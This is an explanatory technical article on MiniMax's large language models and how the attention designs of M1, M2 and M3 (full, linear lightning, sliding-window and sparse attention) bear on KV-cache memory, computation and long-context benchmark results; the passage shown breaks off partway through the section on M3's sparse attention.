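# MiniMax M4: the one-million-token context window and native image and video input

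## What M4 is, and why a million tokens is hard

MiniMax M4 is a large language model that the Chinese company MiniMax released on 3 December 2026. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), of which 66 billion are active for any one token, and a context window of one million tokens. It takes text, images and video as input. So far M4 runs only on MiniMax's own services, which are an API ($0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens), a subscription plan and a coding agent. The company has promised to publish the model's weights, which are its parameters, so that others can run it, but had not done so by 4 December. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), MiniMax wants to complete internal and third-party safety evaluations first and hopes to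 finish them within weeks. Park (2026) points out in *MiniMax M4 출시* that nobody outside the company can reproduce its figures on the model's architecture and serving efficiency until the weights are out. Park's post, on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, is a detailed account of the technical report that MiniMax published with the model.

A token is a small piece of input. In text, it is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. A million tokens of English is roughly 700,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Long contexts come mostly from agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's paper on an earlier generation of its models, describes agent jobs with hundreds of interleaved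 reasoning and action steps. The files, search results and error messages from these steps accumulate in the context.

M4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Like nearly all current language models, it is a Transformer, a stack of layers that each have two steps. The attention step lets a token collect information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes each token by itself. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward step consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. M4 has 68 layers, by Park's account. The first four are ordinary, and each of the other 64 has 384 experts plus one that every token uses. A text token passes through four of the 384. Only about 2.4 per cent of M4's parameters are therefore used for a given token, which reduces the arithmetic. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts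 and the server has to keep all of them loaded. It also doesn't reduce the work in the attention step, which a long context makes harder.

### Attention and its cost

For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to work out how much weight each of them gets, and then adds up their values in those proportions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper behind the Transformer, writes this as

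$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ belongs to one token, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of a query or key. The product $QK^T$ contains the dot product of a query and a key for every pair of tokens, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax turns the numbers in each row into positive weights that add up to one. The dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because vectors with many dimensions tend to have large dot products, which push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish and the network stops learning.

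In a language model a token may only look backwards, so for token number $i$ the formula becomes

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

In full attention, the standard method, the sum runs over every earlier token. A layer does this computation several times in parallel, with different learned projections, and each copy is called a head.

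The sum over all $j\le i$ makes long texts hard to process. Each token is compared with itself and every earlier token, so a text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. That is about half a million for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text a thousand times as long needs about a million times as many comparisons.

How much this matters depends on how much computation the rest of the model needs. MiniMax M2, the company's 2025 model, is a convenient example because it uses full attention and its configuration is public. It has 62 layers, each with 48 query heads of 128 dimensions. Comparing one query with one key takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, and mixing in the value takes the same again, so each head uses about 512 operations per pair of tokens. Over all heads and layers, that is 1.5 million operations per pair. M2 accepts at most about 192,000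 tokens, but if it were extended to a million, attention would need about $7.6\times10^{17}$ operations to read the input. The rest of the model, at two operations per active parameter per token, would need about $2\times10^{16}$, so attention would take nearly forty times as much arithmetic. The two are equal at about 26,000 tokens, which is why attention over the context was a minor part of the computation when windows were short.

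Running a model has two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the input. All the tokens are already available, so the chip can work on them in parallel, and the quadratic computation comes all at once. Blackwell Ultra, the processor in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, does 5 quadrillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic by NVIDIA's figures. A single one would take two and a half minutes to process that million-token input even if it never idled. In decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The chip now processes only one query per head at each step, but it has to compare that query with the keys of the whole context, so each new token takes more computation than the last. For the stretched M2, one token at the end of a million would take about 1.5 trillion operations of attention, against 20 billion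 for everything else.

### The KV cache

Decoding would be far worse if the model had to compute all the earlier keys and values afresh for each new token. It does not have to, because tokens only look backwards and nothing that comes later can change them. The server therefore keeps them in memory, and this store is the KV cache. For each token it takes up

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

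where the 2 stands for one key and one value. M2 has 62 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, that gives 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes, or about 254 KB per token. A page of text with 400 tokens is a file of a couple of kilobytes, and its cache is about 100 MB. M2's full window of 192,000 tokens comes to 50 GB, and a million tokens would come to 254 GB.

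The chip has to read this cache quickly, so the cache is normally kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarce memory attached to an AI chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB of HBM, and one user with a million-token context on M2 would fill 88 per cent of it. The remaining 34 GB is too little for M2's 230 billion parameters, which need 230 GB even at one byte each. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, one of the Chinese chips on which MiniMax runs M4, has 144 GB according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, so this user's cache alone would need a second chip.

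A million-token context is still possible because operators already split large models over many chips, but it is expensive. A server covers its cost by handling many requests at once. The requests share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. As Park explains, an agent's cache grows with every step of its task, so fewer agents fit into HBM at once, and a bigger model leaves less room for them because its weights take up more of that memory. At one byte each, M4's 2.74 trillion parameters would fill about nineteen 950DTs before any cache was stored. MiniMax describes HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its research and development, and both M4's attention mechanism and the system that moves most of its cache to solid-state drives are responses to that constraint.

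Size is only half of the problem, since the chip also has to read the whole cache again for every token it writes. Blackwell Ultra reads 8 TB a second from its HBM, so going through 254 GB takes 32 milliseconds. That caps the output at about 31 tokens a second for this one user, before the chip has read a single weight. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out the general case. For a model of width $d$ that decodes $b$ sequences of length $n$ together, with $n$ no larger than $d$, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic is of the order of

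$$\frac{n}{d}+\frac{1}{b}$$

Chips can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they can fetch data, so this ratio needs to be far below one. The second term comes from reading the weights, and a larger batch shrinks it because each reading serves more sequences. The first term comes from reading the caches, and a larger batch does not reduce it. Once the context is as many tokens long as the model is wide (3,072 for M2), the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. This does not improve at longer contexts, because in ordinary multi-head attention the chip uses each cached number in one multiplication and then has to fetch it again for the next token.

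A server that keeps the cache between requests can also skip most of the prefill when a user sends the same long document again with a new question. TechNode lists M4's price for cached input at $0.05 per million tokens, a sixteenth of the normal rate.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

The number of key-value heads is the easiest factor in the cache formula to cut. In the original design, every query head has its own key head and value head. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention (MQA), in which all query heads share a single key-value head. In a small translation model with eight heads, MQA cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the translation score on the development set fell only from 26.7 to 26.5.

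MQA caused more problems in larger models. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) found that models they had trained with MQA from scratch had frequent spikes in the training loss and then diverged when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. They proposed grouped-query attention (GQA) as a compromise, in which the query heads are divided into groups and each group shares one key-value head. With a single group this is MQA, and with as many groups as heads it is the original design. To test it, they averaged the key and value heads within each group of T5 XXL, an existing Google model, and trained the result for a further 5 per cent of the original training steps. The original took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average over seven summarization, translation and question-answering datasets. MQA took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. GQA with eight groups kept almost all of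 the quality at close to the speed of MQA, taking 0.28 seconds and scoring 47.1.

M2 follows this recipe, with 48 query heads and eight key-value heads. The same formula gives the cache it would have had under the alternatives:

| Design for M2 | Key-value heads | Cache per token | At 192K tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 48 | 1,524 KB | 300 GB | 1,524 GB |
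| Grouped-query attention (M2's actual design) | 8 | 254 KB | 50 GB | 254 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 32 KB | 6 GB | 32 GB |

M4 uses full MQA, with 128 query heads sharing one key-value head, despite its early problems. The 2019 and 2023 experiments are weak evidence about whether this reduces quality at a million tokens, because the longest inputs Ainslie and colleagues used had 2,048 tokens.

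Sharing heads makes the cache smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the context, so nine users with a million tokens each would fill a Blackwell Ultra even under MQA. Sharing heads also doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because every query head still compares its query with every earlier key. Reducing the arithmetic requires a model that attends to only part of the context, or to a summary of it. MiniMax has tried both, and with either approach the model may miss relevant information.

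### Accepted length and usable length

That risk is hard to see from a specification sheet. A million-token context window means that the model accepts an input of that length and produces an answer, but only tests can show whether the answer is still correct.

The simplest test places one fact, the needle, somewhere in a long stretch of unrelated text and ends with a question about it. A typical needle gives a "magic number" for some word. Most models with long windows pass this test easily, though a model can still do worse near the maximum length it accepts. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) tested a model with one billion parameters and a window of a million tokens. On one such task, the model scored 100 at every length up to 512,000 tokens, but 76 at a million.

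Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a harder set of tests, *RULER*, because they thought that finding one needle showed only a superficial grasp of a long text. In some tasks, the text contains many needles of the same form, and the model must find one of them, or all the values that belong to one key. In another, a chain of assignments is scattered through the text (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2), and the model must list every variable that holds the number. In the counting tasks, the model must name the most frequent words in a long list. The evidence for the answer is spread over the whole context, so counting is a good test of any attention mechanism that skips parts of the context, as M4's does.

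Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's effective length as the greatest length at which it still beats the score that Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, reached with 4,000 tokens. They tested 17 models, all with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Only half of them beat that score at 32,000, though almost all had been close to perfect on the single needle. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, and still beat it at 128,000 tokens, the longest input in the test.

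Models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still better at finding things than at counting them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that a full-attention model of M2's design scored 99 on RULER's task of retrieving several needles at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, while its score for picking out the most common words fell from 99 to 90 between those lengths. An average over all of RULER can hide such a drop, because eight of the thirteen tasks are needle tasks, according to the breakdown in *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025), and only two involve counting.

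The third kind of test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), places its needles in a long artificial conversation. The user asks for many short pieces of writing and repeats some requests several times, such as one for a poem about a particular animal. At the end, the model has to reproduce the second of those poems, or the fifth. Several passages fit the description equally well, so the model also has to track their order.

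## 2025 to early 2026: linear attention adopted, then dropped

MiniMax first used linear attention to reduce the compute and memory that long contexts require. A linear attention layer condenses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, so it needs no growing KV cache. The company built two models this way in 2025, MiniMax-Text-01 in January and the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 in June, both with a million-token window. M2, released in October 2025, returned to full attention and had a window one-fifth as long.

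### Lightning attention

The softmax is the reason a model has to keep every key. It applies an exponential to each product $q_i\cdot k_j$, so the layer needs the query and the key at the same moment. Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the product itself as the weight. The output for token $i$ is then

$$o_i^{\top}=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j^{\top}=q_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_{j\le i}k_jv_j^{\top}\Big)$$

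The two forms are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. In the second form, the bracket no longer contains the query, so the model can build it up as it reads and use it for every later query. Each $k_jv_j^{\top}$ is a square table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the head dimension. The running sum of these tables is the layer's state $S$:

$$S_i=S_{i-1}+k_iv_i^{\top},\qquad o_i^{\top}=q_i^{\top}S_i$$

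For example, when $d=2$, the state has two rows. Each token adds its value to the first row in proportion to the first number of its key, and to the second row in proportion to the second.

| Token | Key | Value | First row of the state afterwards | Second row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 0) | (6, 1) | (6, 4) |
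| 4 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (6, 1) | (7, 5) |

The query (1, 0) matches the key of token 1 exactly and reads out the first row of the state. After two tokens, it would have returned (3, 1), the value of token 1. After four tokens, it returns (6, 1), because the key of token 3 partly overlaps with that of token 1 and added 0.6 × (5, 0) to the same row. The state still has only four numbers, and they don't show how much of the 6 came from each token.

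In linear attention, a head with 128 dimensions keeps a state of 128 × 128 numbers, however long the context is. Updating and reading that state takes about 65,000 operations per token. Full attention needs about 512 million operations for the millionth token.

The recurrence is a poor fit for the chips, though. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a million tokens of input would mean a million small steps in a row, while a chip is fast only when it multiplies large matrices in parallel. MiniMax suggests in *MiniMax-01* (2025), its paper on Text-01, that this is why no leading open model had adopted linear attention in the nine years since its invention. MiniMax used a solution by Qin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lightning Attention-2*, which cuts the text into blocks. Within a block, the layer compares all pairs of tokens directly, as in full attention but without the softmax.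 For everything before the block, it uses the state:

$$O_b=\underbrace{\big[(Q_bK_b^{\top})\odot M\big]V_b}_{\text{within the block}}+\underbrace{Q_b\,S_{b-1}}_{\text{earlier blocks}},\qquad S_b=S_{b-1}+K_b^{\top}V_b$$

Here $b$ is the block number, and $S_b$ is the state at the end of block $b$. The mask $M$ sets the products with later tokens to zero. If the blocks in the example have two tokens each, tokens 3 and 4 form the second block. If token 4 has the query (1, 0), it gets (3, 1) from the state after the first block and 0.6 × (5, 0) = (3, 0) from the direct comparison with token 3. Its own key adds nothing, so the total is (6, 1), as before.

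MiniMax's blocks have 256 tokens, so a million tokens take about 3,900 steps instead of a million. The amount of computation is of the order of $nd^2+nBd$ for $n$ tokens and blocks of $B$, which still grows in proportion to $n$. To limit memory traffic, the chip loads one block at a time from HBM into the small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and keeps the state there from one block to the next.

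In practice, Qin and colleagues also multiply lightning attention's old state by a decay factor $\lambda$ at every step, so a token $t$ steps back counts only $\lambda^t$ as much as a new one. With $\lambda=0.99$, a token 100 steps back keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and one 1,000 steps back keeps almost none. The decay rate differs between layers, so some layers draw mostly on nearby tokens.

### Why every eighth layer kept the softmax

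Overlaps like the one in the example are unavoidable in a long text, because a head with 128 dimensions can have at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. Full attention has the same overlaps but can suppress their effect. If the query in the example were ten times as long, (10, 0), the softmax would put 94 per cent of the weight on token 1 and return about (3.1, 0.9), close to the right answer. In linear attention, the same change multiplies every contribution by ten and leaves their proportions unchanged.

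MiniMax saw the effect when it trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters with softmax attention, lightning attention or a hybrid of the two. Models with only lightning attention did about as well as the others on most tests but failed to find needles. MiniMax concluded that pure linear attention was unsuitable for language models. Using softmax attention in every eighth layer solved the problem, and in these tests the hybrid found needles better than the softmax-only model.

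*MiniMax-01* attributes this last result to the size of the running state, which is larger in lightning attention than in softmax attention when both are written as recurrences. This explanation is unconvincing because it leaves out the KV cache, which a softmax layer rereads for every token. It would also wrongly imply that pure lightning attention retrieves well.

Text-01 has 80 layers, 70 with lightning attention and ten with softmax attention, which uses eight key-value heads. By the cache formula, the ten softmax layers store 41 KB per token, or 41 GB for a million tokens. If all 80 layers used softmax, the cache would be 328 GB. The lightning layers together store about 73 million numbers, which take 294 MB at 32 bits each, regardless of the text's length. MiniMax aimed to process a million tokens on one server with eight 80 GB chips, or 640 GB in total. The model's 456 billion parameters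 take 456 GB at one byte each, which leaves 184 GB, enough for the hybrid's cache but not for a 328 GB one.

Computation in the ten softmax layers still grows quadratically with context length, so even at great lengths the hybrid reduces attention arithmetic by at most a factor of eight. A higher share of lightning layers would save more but weaken recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several linear designs at different ratios and found that the ratio hardly affected general language modelling. On RULER, however, models with only linear layers scored between 0.1 and 0.35. When one layer in four used full attention, the score rose to about 0.42, the same level as full attention throughout. MiniMax used full attention in only one layer in eight.

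### What the two models could do

MiniMax lengthened Text-01's training texts in three stages, with 300 billion tokens of training at a length of 128,000, 32 billion at 512,000 and 26 billion at a million. At inference the model still found a single needle in four million tokens, four times the longest text in its training. On RULER, it lost less with length than Google's models of the time did:

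| RULER average, per cent | 4K tokens | 128K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.2 | 91.7 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.0 | 86.0 | 70.9 | – |

On LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code, Text-01 scored 56.5 per cent when it reasoned step by step, compared with 51.4 for GPT-4o and 53.7 for human readers. On the longest texts, those above 128,000 words, Text-01 scored 47.2, while humans again scored 53.7. Another test, MTOB, requires a model to translate into Kalamang, a language with very few texts online, using a grammar book in its context. Text-01 scored 6.0 points without the book and 51.6 with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher with the book, at 57.9, but it also scored higher without it, at 16.8.

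M1 has the same architecture. It is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so the computation needed for long outputs matters too. MiniMax calculated in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that M1 needed less than half as much computation as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to generate 64,000 tokens, and about 25 per cent as much for 100,000. These figures are theoretical counts of arithmetic operations, not measurements of speed. The saving also made training cheaper, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers. Reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, which would have cost about $535,000 to rent.

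M1 came in two versions, which could write up to 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. On MRCR, the test with several similar requests in one conversation, the 80,000-token version scored 73.4 per cent with 128,000 tokens of input and 56.2 per cent with a million. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.8 and 58.8, and the newer version of DeepSeek R1 scored 51.5 at 128,000, the longest input it accepted. In June 2025, M1 was therefore close to the best closed model on long texts and well ahead of other open models. But M1 and Gemini both scored 17 to 18 points lower at the longer length, so neither handled a million tokens as reliably as 128,000.

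### Why M2 went back: multi-hop reasoning

M2's paper gives the model's context window as 192K (196,608) tokens, while the *Supported Models* page in MiniMax's API documentation lists 204,800. M2 has half as many parameters as M1, but because it uses full attention, its cache takes six times as much memory per token. Filling M2's shorter window of 204,800 tokens takes 52 GB of cache, more than M1 needs for a million tokens.

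Haohai Sun, who led the pre-training team, explained the decision on its behalf in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). The first reason he gave was quality. When MiniMax developed Text-01, it compared hybrid and full attention on the usual tests, such as MMLU (knowledge questions), MATH and the first version of LongBench, and the hybrid looked just as good. At a larger scale, however, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks".

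A multi-hop question needs several lookups, each depending on the one before. To say where someone's father was born, a model must first identify the father and then look up his birthplace. Within one pass through the network, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first, so each hop needs at least one layer that can search the text precisely. M2 has 62 such layers and Text-01 had ten. Text-01's lightning layers, which sit between those ten, can help only if their state still holds the needed fact.

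Two theoretical results support the same conclusion, but neither establishes how much this matters in a real model. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) proved that $L+1$ layers of full attention can solve a task with $L$ dependent lookups, and that $L-1$ cannot, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each of them. The impossibility proof holds only if the number of heads times the head dimension times the bits per number is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For two lookups in a million tokens, this limit is 1.01. The product for Text-01 is about 131,000, so the proof does not cover it. Ye and colleagues say that the practical implications need testing.

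Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, studied a single block with one full-attention layer and several recurrent layers, which can be linear-attention layers. To chain two lookups in tables with $n$ entries, such a block needs a capacity (width times precision times roughly the number of layers) that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. For a million entries, $\sqrt n$ is only 1,000, and one of Text-01's blocks has a capacity of several hundred thousand, so this bound doesn't rule it out either. Their experiments gave stronger evidence of a limitation. When they trained small single-block models on artificial lookup tasks, the existing hybrid designs struggled as soon as a task needed more than one lookup.

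MiniMax did not publish scores for the deficit, so outsiders cannot judge its size. The company partly remedied it by developing substitute tests for multi-hop reasoning and improving the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. According to Sun, nobody knew whether these tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other, undetected weaknesses. Finding out would have used a great deal of the computing power that linear attention was supposed to save.

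The weakness in multi-hop reasoning is inherent to linear attention, since no software can recover a fact that a fixed-size state has lost. Other developers still use the method despite this weakness. Eitan and colleagues list Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the prominent models of 2026 that combine a few full-attention layers with many recurrent ones.

### Memory traffic and numerical precision

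Sun's other objections concerned the software and hardware that run a model. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. But existing linear designs do so little arithmetic with each number they load that the chip often waits for memory, even in training, where full attention keeps it busy. Without very careful programming, much of the chip's computing power goes unused.

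The problem was the effort required more than any limit in principle. MiniMax had already written such programs for Text-01. In its tests with three-billion-parameter models, lightning attention trained at the same speed at every length up to 65,536 tokens, and it was the only linear design faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of full attention. But many companies maintained the mature software for full attention, while MiniMax had to maintain its own for lightning attention.

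The sensitivity to numerical precision comes from the recurrent state, which the model updates at every token, so rounding errors can build up. This doesn't happen in a KV cache, because the model writes each key and value only once. Operators therefore prefer to store the cache in 8 bits per number or fewer, which at least halves its size compared with 16 bits. In a common 8-bit format, the next number after 16 is 18, so adding 0.9 to 16 repeatedly always gives 16, and a state stored this way would stop registering new tokens. The state therefore needs more bits. In Text-01 this takes little memory, since the whole state at 32 bits is as large as the cache of about 7,000 tokens, but the chip has to read and write those bytes for every token it generates.

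M1 had its own precision problem. In reinforcement learning, the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it generates them should match those the training software computes for the same tokens. In M1 the correlation was only about 0.9, and the rewards stopped growing. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer and raised the correlation to 0.99 by computing that layer with 32-bit numbers. The lightning layers themselves were therefore not at fault, though the problem had not appeared in MiniMax's smaller softmax models. Sun says better analysis would have caught the problem earlier.

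### Prefix caching and speculative decoding

Requests to a server are rarely completely new. In a conversation, each message is sent with everything that came before it, and an agent resends its whole history after every tool call. With prefix caching, the server keeps the keys and values of earlier requests, finds the longest prefix that a new request shares with one of them, and runs prefill only on the rest. If an agent adds 500 tokens to a history of 100,000, the server processes only the new tokens.

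With full attention, a server can easily reuse its cache when two requests share only their beginning. If the first request has 100,000 tokens and the second shares only the first 60,000, the server uses the part of the cache that covers those 60,000 and ignores the rest. A recurrent state mixes all 100,000 tokens together, so the server cannot work back to the state after 60,000. It can reuse the shared beginning only if it saved a copy of the state at that point.

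Saving copies often enough takes a lot of space. A server that stored Text-01's state every 256 tokens would have about 3,900 copies after a million tokens. At 294 MB each, they would take up 1.1 TB, compared with 41 GB for the softmax layers' KV cache. In practice, servers keep far fewer copies, at selected positions such as the end of each turn in a conversation.

By the summer of 2026, software could do this. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, handles full attention, sliding windows and recurrent states in one index. LMCache's *Hybrid Attention Models*, the documentation of a caching tool, lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and several Qwen models as hybrids for which prefix caching works. MiniMax had used a form of prefix caching with Text-01 on its own inference software, but in 2025 M2's developers lacked general support in the programs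 that other people used. Better software does not remove the need for saved copies.

Speculative decoding generates answers faster. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking four tokens together takes little longer than producing one, because the chip spends most of a decoding step waiting for memory. The server keeps the predictions before the first wrong one and discards the rest. This check keeps the output quality the same. In M2, three small add-on modules make the predictions.

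When guessed tokens are rejected in speculative decoding, the server has to remove them from memory. With a KV cache, it moves the end-of-text marker back a few positions and overwrites what follows. It can't do this with a recurrent state, which has already absorbed the rejected tokens. *ReplaySSM* describes this problem and proposes storing the inputs of the latest tokens along with the state, so that the server can recompute the state up to the last accepted token. This takes extra memory and computation, but only for a handful of tokens at a time. Nemotron 3 and Qwen3.5, both hybrids, use speculative decoding in production. In 2025, Sun had written of the problems with precision, prefix caching and speculative decoding that "all of these seem solvable".

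### The sliding-window experiments

MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention to reduce the compute and memory M2 needed. In this method, each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens just before it. The layer keeps the softmax, needs a cache only for that window, and is much easier to program than linear attention. In a hybrid model, full-attention layers can still give a token information from further back. Text-01's developers had tested such hybrids in 2024 with windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens. At three billion parameters, these scored between 41 and 58 per cent on needle tests, while the lightning hybrid scored 98 per cent.

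For M2, the team took a model that already had full attention, turned part of it into sliding-window attention and continued the pre-training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different shares of window attention and different settings for the position encoding. It mixed the two kinds of attention between layers, and also within a layer, so that every layer would have the same amount of work. Some variants had a sink token, a fixed token at the start that stays visible to every window. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares the full-attention model with one sliding-window hybrid after pre-training:

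| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, most common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| HELMET, learning from examples in the context | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| MTOB, from Kalamang into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
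| MTOB, from English into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The hybrid and the full-attention model are practically equal at 32,000 tokens and on short tests such as MMLU and MATH, so those short tests alone gave no reason to reject the hybrid. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid loses 18 points at counting words, which depends on the whole text, and six at needle-in-a-haystack retrieval. The drop is as large in translation, which requires combining rules and examples from across a grammar book.

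After fine-tuning, the results on agent tasks were mixed. Full attention did better at fixing software bugs (54.7 against 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified) and much better in a simulated telecom help desk (32.5 against 21.0). The hybrid did better in the retail version of the same help-desk test (67.5 against 62.3) and on XBench-ds, a search test (63 against 58). Some gaps are too small to mean much, such as the 1.9-point difference on GAIA, a test for general assistants, which amounts to two of its 103 questions. MiniMax concluded that the hybrid did significantly worse on tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of context and about equally well on shorter ones. MiniMax's team had earlier claimed, in LMSYS's *No Free Lunch*, that all variants "without exception" did extremely poorly on agent tasks, but the published table does not support this.

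Sun attributed the failure to attention heads that specialize in searching the whole text. Retrieval heads copy facts from far back, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what came next. He said these heads form early in pre-training and later training can hardly change them, so the model loses these abilities when a sliding window limits them to nearby text. The team tried to identify such heads and leave them with full attention, but could not find them all. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against converting a finished model to sliding windows, but weaker evidence against building a model with them from the start. Sun himself recommended looking at the long-context results of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, which combine windows with full attention.

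MiniMax has published detailed numbers comparing full attention with sliding windows at M2's scale, but none comparing full attention with the lightning hybrid it had just abandoned, so the case against lightning attention remains unsettled. That case rests on the company's description of the multi-hop deficit and on the extra work of supporting unusual software. Sun presented the return to full attention as provisional. He expected linear and sparse attention to become worthwhile as contexts grew faster than computing power, once there were better long texts to train on and better tests of what models lose when they use more efficient attention.

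## 2026: sparse attention brings back the million-token window in M3

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026 with a window of a million tokens, five times as long as M2's. M3 keeps softmax attention and the whole KV cache rather than returning to linear attention. In most layers, however, each token attends to only about 2,000 of the tokens before it, and the layer makes a new selection for every token. This method is called MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA). *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests it on a model about a quarter of M3's size.

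M3 has about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active per token. The configuration file that MiniMax published with the weights lists 60 layers. The first three use full attention and the other 57 use MSA. Each layer has 64 query heads and four key-value heads, so each group in its grouped-query attention (GQA) has 16 query heads.

### How a layer selects what to read

MSA divides the context into blocks of 128 consecutive tokens, so a million tokens make about 7,800 blocks. In each layer, the indexer, which MiniMax calls the Index Branch, scores the blocks and selects 16. The Main Branch then runs ordinary attention over the tokens in those 16 blocks.

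The indexer has its own small set of queries and keys, which the layer computes with two extra matrices. For each token there is one index query per GQA group and a single index key that all the groups share. The score of an earlier token $j$ for token $i$ and group $r$ is

$$S^{(r)}_{ij}=\frac{q^{\text{idx},(r)}_i\cdot k^{\text{idx}}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{idx}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{idx}}$ is the number of dimensions of an index key, 128 in M3. A block's score is the highest score of any visible token in it:

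$$M^{(r)}_{ib}=\max_{j\in \text{block } b,\; j\le i} S^{(r)}_{ij}$$

The group always reads the block that contains token $i$ itself, called the local block, and fills the other 15 places with the highest-scoring blocks. If $T^{(r)}_i$ is the set of visible tokens in these 16 blocks, the output of each query head in the group is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\in T^{(r)}_i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{l\in T^{(r)}_i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

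This is the formula for full attention with a shorter sum, which has at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 terms however long the context is. The index scores only determine which blocks the layer reads, and the attention weights come from the original queries and keys. The only approximation is that tokens outside the selected blocks get no weight.

A small example shows the selection. Suppose that blocks have three tokens, that a group may read two blocks, and that the current token is the eleventh:

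| Block | Index scores of its tokens | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 4.0, 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 (local) | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The group reads block 4 because it is local and block 1 because it contains the best single match. If the layer ranked blocks by average score, it would read block 2 instead of block 1 and miss that match. Ranking by maximum score works well for finding facts when only one token in a block matters.

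Each of the four groups selects blocks separately, so one layer can read up to 60 distant blocks for a single token. Lai and colleagues plotted a trained model's selections and found that all the groups concentrated on nearby text and the first block, but differed in which other distant blocks they read.

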